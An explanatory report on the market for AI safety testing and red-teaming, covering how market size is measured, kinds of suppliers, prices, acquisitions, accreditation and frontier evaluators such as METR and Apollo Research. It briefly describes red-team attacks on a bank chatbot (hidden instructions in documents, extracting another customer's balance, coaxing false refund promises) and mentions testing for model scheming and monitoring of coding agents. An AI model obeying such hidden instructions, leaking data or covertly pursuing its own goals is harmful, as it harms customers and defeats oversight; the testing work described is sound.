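# The market for AI safety testing and red-teaming services: its size, its structure and why estimates differ

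## What the services are and what "market size" measures

AI safety testing means checking AI systems for dangerous abilities, security holes, bias and breaches of rules. Firms, non-profits and certification bodies do this for companies that build or use AI systems, some of them for free. Published estimates of the market's size vary widely. The research firm Dell'Oro Group (2026), in *AI Systems Security Market to Rise from Zero to Nearly $8 B*, put sales of products that protect AI systems at "essentially zero" in May 2026, while a forecast from Gartner (2026), another research firm, implies about $2.8 billion for the same year. Dell'Oro expects nearly $8 billion in 2030, while *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) cites a forecast of $276 billion for that year by the venture investor Juniper Ventures.

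These figures cover different services, and they do not all measure the same quantity.

### The services, applied to one chatbot

A bank might build a website chatbot to answer customers' questions by licensing a general-purpose language model from an AI developer, giving it written instructions, connecting it to account records and adding filters that block some questions and answers. Several kinds of supplier might offer to work on the chatbot.

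AI evaluation is structured testing of what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it and how it behaves. To test a bank's chatbot, an evaluator would write perhaps a thousand questions of the sort customers send (what an overdraft costs, how to dispute a card payment) and agree the right answers with the bank's staff. The evaluator would then put the whole set to the chatbot several times, varying the wording because a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's output. *Under the radar?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) lists this sensitivity among the weaknesses of tests built on fixed questions. At the end, the bank would get a table showing the share of correct answers on each topic and how much that share varied between runs.

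Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. A red team testing a bank's chatbot would pose as a fraudster and try to get it to reveal another customer's balance. The team might also hide an instruction in a document that the chatbot reads, or persuade it to promise a refund that the bank never offered. It would then hand over a list of the attacks that worked, with transcripts, a judgement of how serious each one is and suggested repairs. A short list may mean that the chatbot is robust or that the team is weak, and the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that testers lack standard methods for comparing results. The institute also describes red teaming as slow and expensive, and says the right experts are hard to recruit.

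*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) follows CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in treating red teaming as one part of a larger programme of testing and evaluation. On that view, a market figure for evaluation already includes red teaming, so adding a separate red-teaming figure counts some work twice.

An AI audit checks a system or company against stated criteria, such as a law, a technical standard or the bank's own policy, and ends in a formal finding. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes several types. A bias audit looks for unfair bias in a system's inputs and outputs, so the auditor might send the chatbot matched questions from customers of different backgrounds and compare the answers. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its internal policies and outside rules, so the auditor would also read the complaints log and find out who approved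 the launch. A conformity assessment checks whether a product meets the relevant requirements before it goes on the market. In each case the bank receives either a signed finding that the chatbot or the bank meets the criteria, or a list of where it falls short.

Experts disagree about how evaluation relates to auditing. Of 16 interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute, two described evaluation as part of auditing and two others described the reverse. The interviewees agreed more widely that audits have a broader scope, which includes how a company develops and governs its systems. For frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for more than most current practice. It proposes that outside auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public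 information.

AI assurance is the wider activity of measuring, checking and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted. It includes advice, audits, tools and certification. An assurance firm might help the bank write a risk assessment, train its staff, choose an evaluator and install software that tracks the chatbot's error rate. The bank would then have a set of procedures, evidence to show its board or its regulator, and perhaps a certificate. Certification confirms that a product, process or person meets a standard. Accreditation confirms that an organisation is competent to certify, test or inspect, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

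It is debatable how many of these services count as assurance. The UK government's introduction states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Yet *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the government's technology ministry, DSIT, counts consulting and training among the main products of assurance suppliers, even though the standards are still in development. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for checks of the technology and uses "assurance" for checks of both technology and process, partly because "audit" sounds punitive.

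The market for securing AI consists of products and services that protect AI systems from attack and misuse. For the bank, a supplier would install software between the customer and the model that inspects each message and blocks suspicious ones. The bank would pay regularly for the running software and might not receive a report. Nearly 60 vendors sell in this field, according to ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*, and their products cover model security, validation, protection while a system runs, and the security of AI agents. Validation is the closest of these to testing. An AI program that the bank uses to detect intruders on its network belongs to a different market, AI for cybersecurity.

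Buyers know some of these terms far better than others. In a DSIT-commissioned survey of 1,347 British business leaders, 94% were familiar with performance testing and 35% with red teaming. A survey of spending on "red teaming" could easily miss some companies that had bought it under another name.

### What the tester examines, and who employs the tester

The bank did not build the model inside its chatbot. The model's developer may have tested it thoroughly, including for whether it would help with a cyberattack, but those tests cannot show whether the chatbot will leak an account balance, because the model was not yet connected to the bank's accounts. The instructions, filters and tools around a model all affect its behaviour. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that even small changes to an application can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may override the model's safety features. Brundage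 and colleagues also treat the organisation as something to study, since weak information security or poor decisions inside a company can cause harm even if it never releases the model.

The distinction between testing models and testing applications affects market size because the number of potential buyers is so different. Only a handful of developers can commission tests of the leading models, but hundreds of applications may run on any one model, and each application's owner might pay to have it tested. Market size also depends on how often buyers pay for tests. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. A buyer who accepts that argument will pay for continuous checks, while others may pay only once.

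The bank could also do the work itself. In-house testing is done by a company's own staff, while a third-party evaluator is organisationally separate from the company that builds or uses the system. Both may use the same techniques, but an outsider adds credibility. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes internal audits as useful for improving a product but notes that the public and other outside parties do not see them as independent.

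Organisations with strong technical teams tend to test AI in-house, while those with less expertise rely on contractors, at least in British defence and security, where Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) interviewed officials and suppliers for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. One intelligence organisation does nearly all its checks in-house and buys outside tools only for certain specialist tasks; security bodies adopted AI early, when there were few suppliers to hire. In-house testing costs money in salaries and computing time, but it involves no sale, and neither does testing that a non-profit does free of charge.

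### Four quantities that go by the name of "market size"

Imagine a firm, Calder Testing, that is the only company in its country that tests bank chatbots. Twenty banks each pay it £100,000 a year. Calder spends £800,000 on computing time, software and freelance help to do the work. Each of the 20 banks also spends £75,000 on having its own staff prepare and repeat the tests. Another 380 banks in the country run similar chatbots but buy no testing.

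| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gross value added | £2.0 million − £0.8 million | £1.2 million |
| Suppliers' revenue | 20 × £100,000 | £2.0 million |
| Customers' spending, own staff included | 20 × (£100,000 + £75,000) | £3.5 million |
| Potential demand | 400 × £100,000 | £40 million |

Each result is a correct answer to some question about the size of this market, and the largest is 33 times the smallest.

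Most people take "market size" to mean suppliers' revenue. Customers' spending should equal that revenue if the researcher counts only payments to outside firms, but banks surveyed about their spending on testing may well include their own testers' wages. Trade can also make the two figures differ for a country, because revenue is counted where the supplier is based and spending where the customer is. A country that exports a lot of testing therefore has a larger market measured by revenue than by spending.

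Gross value added (GVA) is a firm's output minus the goods and services it buys in, as defined in the UK government's *Economic Estimates* (2025). It prevents double counting. In one case mentioned by Karner and colleagues, the police asked the National Physical Laboratory to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. Adding up both suppliers' revenue would count the subcontracted work twice, whereas adding up their GVA would count it once, because the laboratory's figure excludes what it paid the company.

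The gap between revenue and GVA is large in this industry. Large British AI companies generate about 60p of GVA for each £1 of revenue, the same ratio as Calder, and smaller companies much less, according to the UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study*. The government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the whole British AI sector's 2024 revenue at £23.9 billion and its GVA at £11.8 billion. The growth rates also differ, with revenue up 68% in a year and GVA up 103%.

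People who repeat these figures sometimes confuse the measures. DSIT estimated that British AI assurance firms generate £1.01 billion in GVA, but *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), an article from the accountancy body ICAEW, describes the sum as "estimated revenues of just over £1bn". The mistake is understandable because DSIT's executive summary gives the amount at one point without naming the measure.

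Potential demand is the most speculative of the four, since most of the money has not been spent yet. The £40 million in the table assumes that all 400 banks would buy at today's price. Some would surely test in-house instead, and a market of that size would attract competitors, who might push the price down. Plausible estimates therefore vary widely. DSIT put the gap between British suppliers' current turnover and possible demand at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion.

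### Growth rates and methods of estimation

Most forecasts express growth as a compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the constant yearly rate that links a starting value to an end value:

CAGR = (end value ÷ starting value)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

Capital Economics' *AI activity in UK businesses* (2022), for example, put British companies' spending on AI technologies at £16.7 billion in 2020 and, in its central scenario, £30.3 billion in 2025. The end value is 1.814 times the starting value, and the fifth root of 1.814 is about 1.126, so the CAGR is roughly 12.6%. The rate depends only on the two end points, so spending could jump one year and stall the next without changing it. Differences in the rate also compound. A £1 billion market reaches about £2.5 billion after five years at 20% annual growth and about £5.4 billion at 40%. The CAGR is undefined when the starting value is zero, so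 a forecast like Dell'Oro's, taken literally, has none.

A top-down estimate starts from a larger market and assumes a share of it. An analyst who knew that the banks in Calder's country spend £1 billion a year on chatbots might assume that 1% of this goes on testing and arrive at £10 million, five times what Calder earns. Even if the £1 billion is reliable, the 1% is a guess, and the estimate changes in proportion to it. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways used this method for the United Kingdom. They applied the country's 8.5% share of the world cybersecurity market in 2022 to the $276 billion global forecast and got almost $24 billion in annual revenue by 2030. They concede that the return is hard to predict. If the global forecast were ten times too high, the British figure would be too, even if 8.5% were the right share. The method needs very little data, so it is common for young markets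 where nobody has a list of the suppliers.

A bottom-up estimate counts firms or customers and adds up their sales, staff or spending. The UK government's *Digital and technologies economic statistics technical report* (2026) estimates turnover, employment and GVA from data on 107,082 individual companies, because the standard industry codes represent fast-changing technologies poorly. Capital Economics counted customers instead, and estimated that 432,000 British companies had adopted AI by 2020, with average spending ranging from £9,500 at a small business to £1.6 million at a large one. The method needs a complete list and a rule for which sales to count at firms that do several things. If Calder also earned £3 million from website security tests, its accounts would show £5 million, and an analyst who used the whole figure would put the chatbot-testing market at two and a half times its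 true size. In the UK government's earlier study of the AI sector, diversified companies brought in about half of the £10.6 billion in AI revenue, so about half of the total depended on a judgement about which sales to count.

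## The firms that test AI systems for business customers

Most companies that test AI systems for business customers also sell something else, such as network security, labelled data or financial audits. A bank that wanted an outsider to test its chatbot could hire a security company, a marketplace for freelance hackers, a supplier of human testers, a software start-up, an accountancy firm or a certification body. The service would differ considerably between them. METR, Apollo Research and government institutes concentrate on the most advanced models instead.

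### What each kind of supplier sells

Cybersecurity companies sell AI red teaming as an extension of penetration testing, in which a client hires testers to break into its own systems. CrowdStrike, one of the largest, offers three versions on its sales page, *AI Red Team Services*. Its staff will run a penetration test on an application built around a language model, imitate a real attacker in an exercise tailored to the client's systems, or attack while a second team practises defending. The page lists no prices. Other firms divide the work by how often the client changes its software. KirkpatrickPrice's options, listed in *AI Security Testing*, include a single baseline test for a new AI feature and a continuous service for companies that constantly release updates.

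Many buyers commission a test because their own customers want proof of one. When testers ask clients about their goals, most first say that someone has requested a report, according to *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), a guide by the American security assessor Schellman. Such a client may want the cheapest test that produces a respectable report.

Bug-bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd connect companies with freelance hackers, who earn a reward for each flaw they find. HackerOne says it has more than 750 active hackers who specialise in attacking AI systems. A client can run an open-ended bounty programme, hold a contest with a deadline, order a test of a whole application, or pay for a spot check on one small feature such as a chatbot. HackerOne distinguishes safety testing, which looks for harmful output such as bomb-making instructions,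 from security testing, which looks for ways to reach private data or tamper with the system. Clients pay for both the platform and the hackers' rewards, so they spend more than the platform keeps.

Data-labelling firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI pay large numbers of people to write, rank and correct the examples that developers use to train models. The same people can test models by writing attacks or grading answers. The firms sell mainly to AI developers, and one contract may cover both training data and testing, so a labelling firm's total sales are a poor guide to its testing income.

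Specialist start-ups mostly sell software. Mindgard's product attacks a client's AI system automatically, while Patronus sells tools that check a model's answers for errors and unsafe content. Gray Swan sells commercial products and runs public contests in which people try to break models. LMArena built its business on a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and it sells evaluations to model developers.

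Firms usually charge for such software by subscription, by usage or both. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, gives away its basic tool and allows up to 10,000 test prompts a month for red teaming. As Sacra's *Free Tier as Distribution Engine* explains, customers start paying when they want shared dashboards, access controls, compliance reports or more capacity. The expensive part for Promptfoo is running the models that write the attacks and grade the results. That cost rises with use, and payments from larger customers also help cover it.

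Start-ups argue that software finds more weaknesses for less money. CalypsoAI, which sells automated red teaming, complained in *A New Pricing Standard for AI Red-Teaming* (2025) that manual tests are expensive and infrequent, and promised to add more than 10,000 attack prompts to its library every month. A large library is useful for repeating known attacks after every update, but less obviously useful for finding weaknesses specific to one customer's system, such as a bank chatbot that promises refunds to anyone who claims to be a branch manager. The number of prompts also doesn't measure how many distinct weaknesses they expose.

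The Big Four accountancy firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and other consultancies sell AI assurance to companies that often already buy their audits or advice. They report revenue only for broad lines of business, so their figures don't show how much comes from AI testing. *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), by the DRCF, a group of British regulators, draws on interviews with assurance providers. Larger providers were more likely to offer a full technical audit with tailored recommendations, while smaller ones often reviewed only a client's governance. However, large firms might lack expertise in narrow subjects such as facial recognition. Providers most often named reputation as their clients' reason for buying, although foreign regulation was becoming more important.

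Accredited assessors and certification bodies, such as Schellman and the British Standards Institution (BSI), check organisations against published standards. The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. A bank with this certificate has shown an assessor its policies, records and responsibilities. The certificate does not mean that anyone has tried to make the bank's chatbot reveal an account balance, and Schellman recommends that clients buy a penetration test as well. Certification brings assessors steady income because they return for regular checks and certificates expire.

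### One engagement from scope to retest

A small red-team engagement takes one to two weeks, according to Schellman's *Effective AI Red Teaming & Penetration Testing of GenAI Solutions* (2024). The firm says that what the industry calls "AI red teaming" is closer to penetration testing than to a traditional red-team exercise. Other suppliers publish details of particular steps, and these details together give a fairly complete picture of what a bank would buy.

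The tester sets the scope of the test by first asking where the model comes from. If the bank reaches a licensed model over the internet, the model's developer is responsible for securing its own servers, and the tester concentrates on the bank's side, including its access keys and the way the website displays answers. If the bank has trained the model further on its own records, the tester also needs to examine those records and check whether the model leaks them. Schellman recommends asking what the worst possible outcome would be. For a bank, this might be a stranger reading a customer's statements, and the tester would plan attacks that try to cause it. Gathering information about the system takes a day or two, and turning it into attack scenarios takes another day or two.

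Suppliers ask for different amounts of access. djinn six, a small red-teaming firm, works only through the connections that a client exposes and asks for no model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data or customer data. Schellman wants more background, and its *AI Red Teaming* describes planning sessions about the systems behind the chatbot. A bank could not hand over the weights of a licensed model even if the tester wanted them. Assurance providers told the DRCF that access is especially difficult when another company built the system. Some get access by placing their own staff in the client's team, and others have clients write a right of access into contracts with developers.

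Testers attack the system both with automated tools and by hand. A tool might send a bank's chatbot hundreds of known tricks overnight, and a person would then follow up on the odd responses. One response might reveal the name of an internal database, which the tester would use in the next attempt. Schellman's testers then attack the infrastructure around the model and may try to deceive the employees who support it.

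A chatbot can refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* therefore recommends running each prompt several times and reporting risk as a probability. If an attack works 5% of the time, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of missing it. With ten independent attempts, that chance falls to 0.95^10, or about 60%, and with 50 it falls to about 8%. Each attempt also uses paid computing time. If the bank's model developer bills the bank for that time, part of the testing budget doesn't go to the testing firm.

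The bank receives a report that lists each weakness. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, rates how severe each finding is and how hard it is to exploit, and describes how an attacker could do so. Schellman includes screenshots and instructions for reproducing each problem, and offers a closing call of about an hour.

**Retest.** After the bank has made repairs, the tester repeats the successful attacks. HiltLock, an automated service, returns a verdict of fixed, still failing or regressed. Even if the repair did nothing, the attack that worked 5% of the time would have a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row, and it takes 59 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%. A careful retest can therefore need more attempts than the original discovery. TrustedSec, another security consultancy, lists follow-up validation among the five main influences on the price of a red-team engagement.

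### Prices and revenues

Few suppliers publish prices, and the published ones vary widely. Software Secured, a Canadian penetration-testing firm, charges at least $10,800 for an AI test. The software vendor Aona AI expected an AI red-team engagement in 2026 to last two to four weeks and cost AU$15,000 to AU$80,000, or roughly US$10,000 to US$55,000.

Prices for ordinary red teaming, which attacks a company's networks, buildings or staff, provide a rough check on these amounts. The security firm Bulletproof lists a rate of £1,400 a day for British public-sector buyers in its *Red Teaming G-Cloud Price List* (2024). At that rate, one tester would cost £7,000 to £14,000 for the one to two weeks that Schellman describes, which is roughly similar to Software Secured's starting price. TrustedSec puts the typical cost of ordinary red teaming at $40,000 to $80,000 for a company with 100 to 1,000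 employees, and at $100,000 or more for advanced work.

Annual contracts with large platforms can cost far more. HackerOne lists a 12-month contract for penetration testing at $500,000 on Amazon's marketplace for business software. The listing describes AI red teaming alongside five other products but doesn't price it separately. On the same marketplace, Protect AI lists a year of its AI red-teaming tool at $1.00, presumably a placeholder for a negotiated price.

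These are asking prices, and large customers usually negotiate. Even so, they differ so much that multiplying customers by price gives an unreliable estimate of the market. If 1,000 companies bought tests in a year, Software Secured's starting price would give a market of $10.8 million and HackerOne's listed price would give $500 million. The second figure would also include a lot of testing unrelated to AI.

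Fewer firms disclose their revenues than their prices. The most useful disclosure is from spring 2025, when The Information, a technology news site, obtained sales figures from several start-ups that sell evaluation software. Weights & Biases, whose tools help developers build AI models, was earning $50 million a year by December 2024. About 2% of this, or about $1 million a year, came from Weave, its product for testing and evaluating AI applications, which had been on sale for less than a year. That is roughly the price of two HackerOne contracts. The Information described revenue at other evaluation start-ups as modest too, and found that corporate customers had been slow to buy.

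Businesses have adopted much more AI since then, so the figures are a poor guide to sales in late 2026. They still show how misleading a company's total value can be. In March 2025, CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, agreed to buy Weights & Biases for more than $1 billion. An analyst who classified Weights & Biases as an AI evaluation company and counted all its revenue would have overstated its evaluation sales fiftyfold.

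Usage figures can mislead in the same way. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used their software and that 130,000 used it every month. The basic tool is free, so many of them may never have paid. A company whose developers test their own chatbot with free software is doing in-house testing.

### Start-ups bought by larger companies

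Larger companies have bought many of the best-known start-ups. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025, Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, F5 to buy CalypsoAI, and Zscaler to buy SPLX. The table shows four other deals.

| Buyer | Firm | Date | Price | Product that takes in the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Completed in 2025 | $700 million | Prisma AIRS |
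| OpenAI | Promptfoo | Agreed in March 2026 | Undisclosed | Frontier |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler | Agreed in November 2026 | $400 million (press report) | Falcon Observe |
| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Agreed in November 2026 | $95 million (press report) | Falcon Guardian |

The Protect AI price comes from Zacks, an investment research firm. CrowdStrike did not disclose what it would pay in its two deals, and the figures for them come from the *Wall Street Journal* (Otto, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, 2026). Estimates of Promptfoo's value before its sale differ. PitchBook, a financial data company, put it at $119 million after a funding round in 2025 (Security Boulevard, *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents*, 2026), while Sacra gives about $85.5 million for that year's round.

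Companies outside the security industry have also bought AI testing and security firms. Red Hat, which sells open-source business software, announced in December 2025 that it had bought Chatterbox Labs, a London firm that tests models for safety. Red Hat planned to add the tests to its own AI platform. Anaconda, whose software many data scientists use, bought the AI security firm Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). SecurityWeek counted 426 mergers and acquisitions in the security industry in 2025, only 13 of which involved AI companies. By the following June, Palmer's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) described the purchase of AI tools as a theme of the year.

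Sales are hard to infer from a purchase price, because the buyer also pays for staff, technology and expected growth, and young software companies can sell for very different multiples of their revenue. Dreadnode's reported price would imply sales of $9.5 million a year at ten times revenue, but only $1.9 million at 50 times. The larger price, for Fiddler, covers much more than testing. Fiddler's software checks AI agents before launch, but it also records their decisions and blocks harmful messages once they are in use (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). Dreadnode, which attacks models and agents with more than 100 known methods, is much closer to a pure red-teaming business.

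Large vendors have a commercial reason to buy such firms. In a survey of more than 200 cybersecurity leaders for McKinsey's *The cybersecurity provider's next opportunity*, customers said they would look first to their existing suppliers for help securing AI and go elsewhere if those suppliers fell short. A security company that already serves thousands of businesses can sell a start-up's tests to them far more easily than the start-up could. McKinsey advises vendors to assemble broad packages by acquiring companies or bundling existing products.

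### How testing revenue disappears from view

Calder Testing, the imaginary firm that tests chatbots for 20 banks, has revenue of £2 million a year, all of it from testing. If a security company with sales of £500 million buys Calder and nothing else changes, the banks still pay for the same testing. But the combined accounts show £502 million, and an outsider cannot pick out the £2 million that comes from testing.

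When services are bundled, even the seller may have no single correct figure for its testing revenue. Suppose each bank already pays the new owner £300,000 a year for security software, and the owner includes Calder's tests at no extra charge. There are at least three ways to work out the testing revenue from the 20 banks.

- The banks pay nothing extra for the tests, so testing revenue is zero.
- The tests used to cost £100,000 per bank, so testing revenue is still £2 million.
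- The tests make up a quarter of what the two products cost separately (£100,000 out of £400,000), so a quarter of each £300,000 subscription is for testing, and the total is £1.5 million.

Accountants often use the third method to divide up the price of a package, but companies rarely publish the result for each product, so an analyst has to choose a method or guess. An analyst who wants to report a large market can count the whole £6 million in subscriptions as AI security, which gives a higher figure than any of the three methods.

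Some companies sell AI testing as part of a larger package, which makes the revenue from testing hard to separate. Palo Alto Networks includes red teaming in Prisma AIRS, which also scans models and protects them while they run. The red-teaming part draws on more than 500 attack methods, according to the company's *The 3Cs of AI Red Teaming*. Zacks reported that Prisma AIRS had an "eight-figure pipeline" within weeks of its launch. That figure covers deals for the whole package that salespeople hope to close, so it gives neither the revenue of Prisma AIRS nor the share that comes from testing. HackerOne bundles on a smaller scale. It sells a new test for hidden instructions that hijack AI agents as part of its existing AI engagements, so demand for the test would show up only as higher sales of those engagements.

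OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo changes who does the testing and how it is counted. OpenAI (2026) says automated red teaming will become "a native part" of Frontier, its platform on which businesses build and run AI agents. A company that once paid Promptfoo to test its agents might then test them in-house, using software from the supplier whose platform it is checking. Promptfoo's founders have promised to keep the software open source, which lets outsiders inspect the tests, but a customer that needs an independent opinion would still have to hire someone else.

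Acquisitions therefore move estimates in opposite directions, depending on the method. When a large company buys an independent testing firm, estimates that add up the sales of independent firms fall, while those that count every product with a testing feature rise sharply.

### The state of the trade

The remaining independent firms have trouble showing buyers what they are worth. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a non-profit that advocates independent checks on AI, draws on interviews with three practitioners: Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation start-up Humane Intelligence, Shea Brown of the assurance firm BABL AI, and Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which assesses companies' security and compliance. All three work for firms that would gain from a larger market, and three interviews cannot represent a whole industry. However, their complaints about missing standards and unclear definitions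 closely match what the DRCF's interviewees said about two years earlier.

The most basic problem is that evaluators and clients have to decide for each job what a good result would be. Chowdhury has to help clients define this "a hundred percent of the time". One client, a carmaker or a supplier to one, worried that an AI assistant would distract drivers, and her firm had to design a test because none existed for this. Such work takes expert time, and much of it can't be reused for the next client. Sales can therefore grow only about as fast as firms can hire, and the DRCF's interviewees found it hard to hire people with the right mix of skills.

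AI agents make the work even harder. An agent that processes insurance claims makes a long series of decisions and might face an enormous number of situations. Brown said that an outside auditor often has to settle for red teaming, or for testing the parts separately and judging that the whole is probably safe. Two honest firms could do this differently and reach different conclusions about the same agent.

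Buyers also struggle to judge firms before hiring them. Brown says clients "can't really tell who's legitimate" and may have little to go on except impressive LinkedIn profiles. Large companies call one of a few well-known names, which favours established firms whatever the quality of their tests. The market is also hard to research because AI evaluators have no professional register like those for accountants and doctors, so an analyst who wants to count them must decide case by case which companies qualify.

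It is also unclear whether the evaluator, the bank or the model's developer should be liable if a bank's chatbot passes an evaluation and then gives a stranger access to an account. Fathom argues that this uncertainty keeps some firms out of the market and makes evaluations less useful to clients as a legal defence. Brown would like insurers to offer policies designed for AI auditors instead of general professional cover.

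Fathom takes encouragement from the older testing, inspection and certification industry, which it values at more than $400 billion worldwide. The comparison suggests that independent checks can become a large business once standards exist. But it doesn't show how large the market for AI checks will be, because the total covers a vast range of other goods, such as toasters, and regulators require many of those checks.

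### The argument over accreditation

Brown would build accreditation before any other missing institution. Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, argued at greater length for stricter rules in November 2026, after several large AI developers promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors or evaluators. She pointed out that the agreement does not define who may do this work or what counts as independence (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could both keep the promise even if one hired a demanding examiner and the other a friendly one.

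Desai says a favourable report could mislead if the evaluator had helped design the safeguards it examined, or had agreed to a scope so narrow that it left out the serious risks. Customers who saw only the conclusion would not know. She therefore wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent review of the assessors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate" as a further check on competence and impartiality.

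Schellman sells the accredited assurance that the article recommends, and a note above the article discloses this. If developers had to choose accredited assessors, Schellman would face fewer competitors. Its argument therefore needs careful examination, but the conflict of interest that Desai describes is common. Many of the providers that the DRCF interviewed offered to help with the weaknesses they found, and larger providers were generally the most involved in this work. A firm that repairs a client's safeguards one year and examines them the next is judging its own work. A strict independence rule would make it choose between the two sources of income.

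A more serious difficulty is that accreditors need a standard to judge firms against. They can already check whether an assessor follows the rules for certifying management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, but Brown says there are "no hard standards" for how much testing of an AI system's behaviour is sufficient. Accreditation could still help a bank avoid the worst suppliers by confirming that a firm keeps proper records, employs qualified people and manages conflicts of interest, but it could not yet confirm that the firm would find an attack that works 5% of the time. Desai partly concedes this, writing that neither assurance experience nor technical skill alone qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

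Accreditation would also cost assessors money, and they would probably pass some of that cost on to customers. Desai warns that smaller developers must be able to afford the process. Accreditation could make the market larger or smaller. Suppose 1,000 companies each buy a $10,000 test, spending $10 million in total, and accreditation doubles the price. Revenue would rise to $12 million if 400 of them stopped buying, but fall to $8 million if 600 did. Accreditation might also persuade companies to buy tests for the first time because they could trust the results, but nobody has good evidence on how many would.

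## Who tests the most advanced models, and how much of it is paid for

The most advanced models raise larger worries than a bank's chatbot does. A model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, or break into computer systems that nobody told it to attack. Only a handful of outside organisations, a few government institutes and the developers' own staff test for dangerous abilities and for misalignment, which means pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Much of this work never appears as a sale, because donors or taxpayers fund it and developers contribute access and computing time instead of money.

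### The outside evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do without human help and whether their developers could lose control of them. Its website names 25 technical and seven operations staff. Nearly all its income comes from donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a grant through a funding initiative at TED, and press reports put METR's share at about $17 million. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but it accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all piloted risk assessments with METR, but this work would add nothing to a count of sales to developers.

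Apollo Research charges for its tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. It generally asks clients for "fair market value", according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, and it takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates. In January 2026 Apollo left its non-profit sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits but has a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change because demand for its tests was growing too fast for a non-profit to meet. Juniper Ventures, the source of the $276 billion forecast for 2030, is an investor in Apollo and so has a financial interest in the market it forecast.

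Apollo is also becoming harder to classify. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that evaluations have become the "second priority" of the company's research on scheming, behind the study of how scheming arises. Apollo has also built Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents and blocks undesirable actions. If Watcher sells well, most of Apollo's revenue could come from securing AI rather than evaluating it.

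Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a for-profit start-up that tests models' hacking abilities for developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It announced in 2025 that it had raised $80 million, but it does not publish accounts. SecureBio is a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone create a dangerous virus. Philanthropic grants support it, and developers have cited its results when releasing models. Neither organisation's income from developers is public.

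The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), another non-profit, opened in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI. According to press coverage of the launch, it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough to fund 14 staff for two years. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free credits from six companies, according to MINT Research, which follows AI oversight.

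AVERI wants to make audits of frontier developers comparable. In its founding paper, Brundage and colleagues propose outside auditors with deep access and define four AI Assurance Levels. These range from time-limited examinations of particular systems at the lowest level to continuous checks of a developer at the highest, using methods meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced. An analyst who assumed the highest level would forecast a much larger market from the same few customers, because auditors would work all year.

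Little of this work appears in anyone's sales figures, as a recent AVERI project shows. AVERI received no payment for testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, which it reported on in August 2026. The test ran on secure hardware that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. Hiding the questions matters because a developer that sees them could prepare for them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders cannot fully trust an evaluator's results unless the evaluator has privacy too. The secure hardware added less than 5% to the computing cost, and MINT Research reports that the main expense was staff time for legal agreements and code review. Google received a confidential report, but no score was made public.

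Payment can vary even within one programme. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. Transluce, a non-profit, is taking no fee for its six weeks there. OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing devices and desks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. METR's policy rules out a fee and Apollo normally asks for one, so the programme probably counts as a sale for at most two of the four, Apollo and Goodfire.

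### Government institutes and in-house teams

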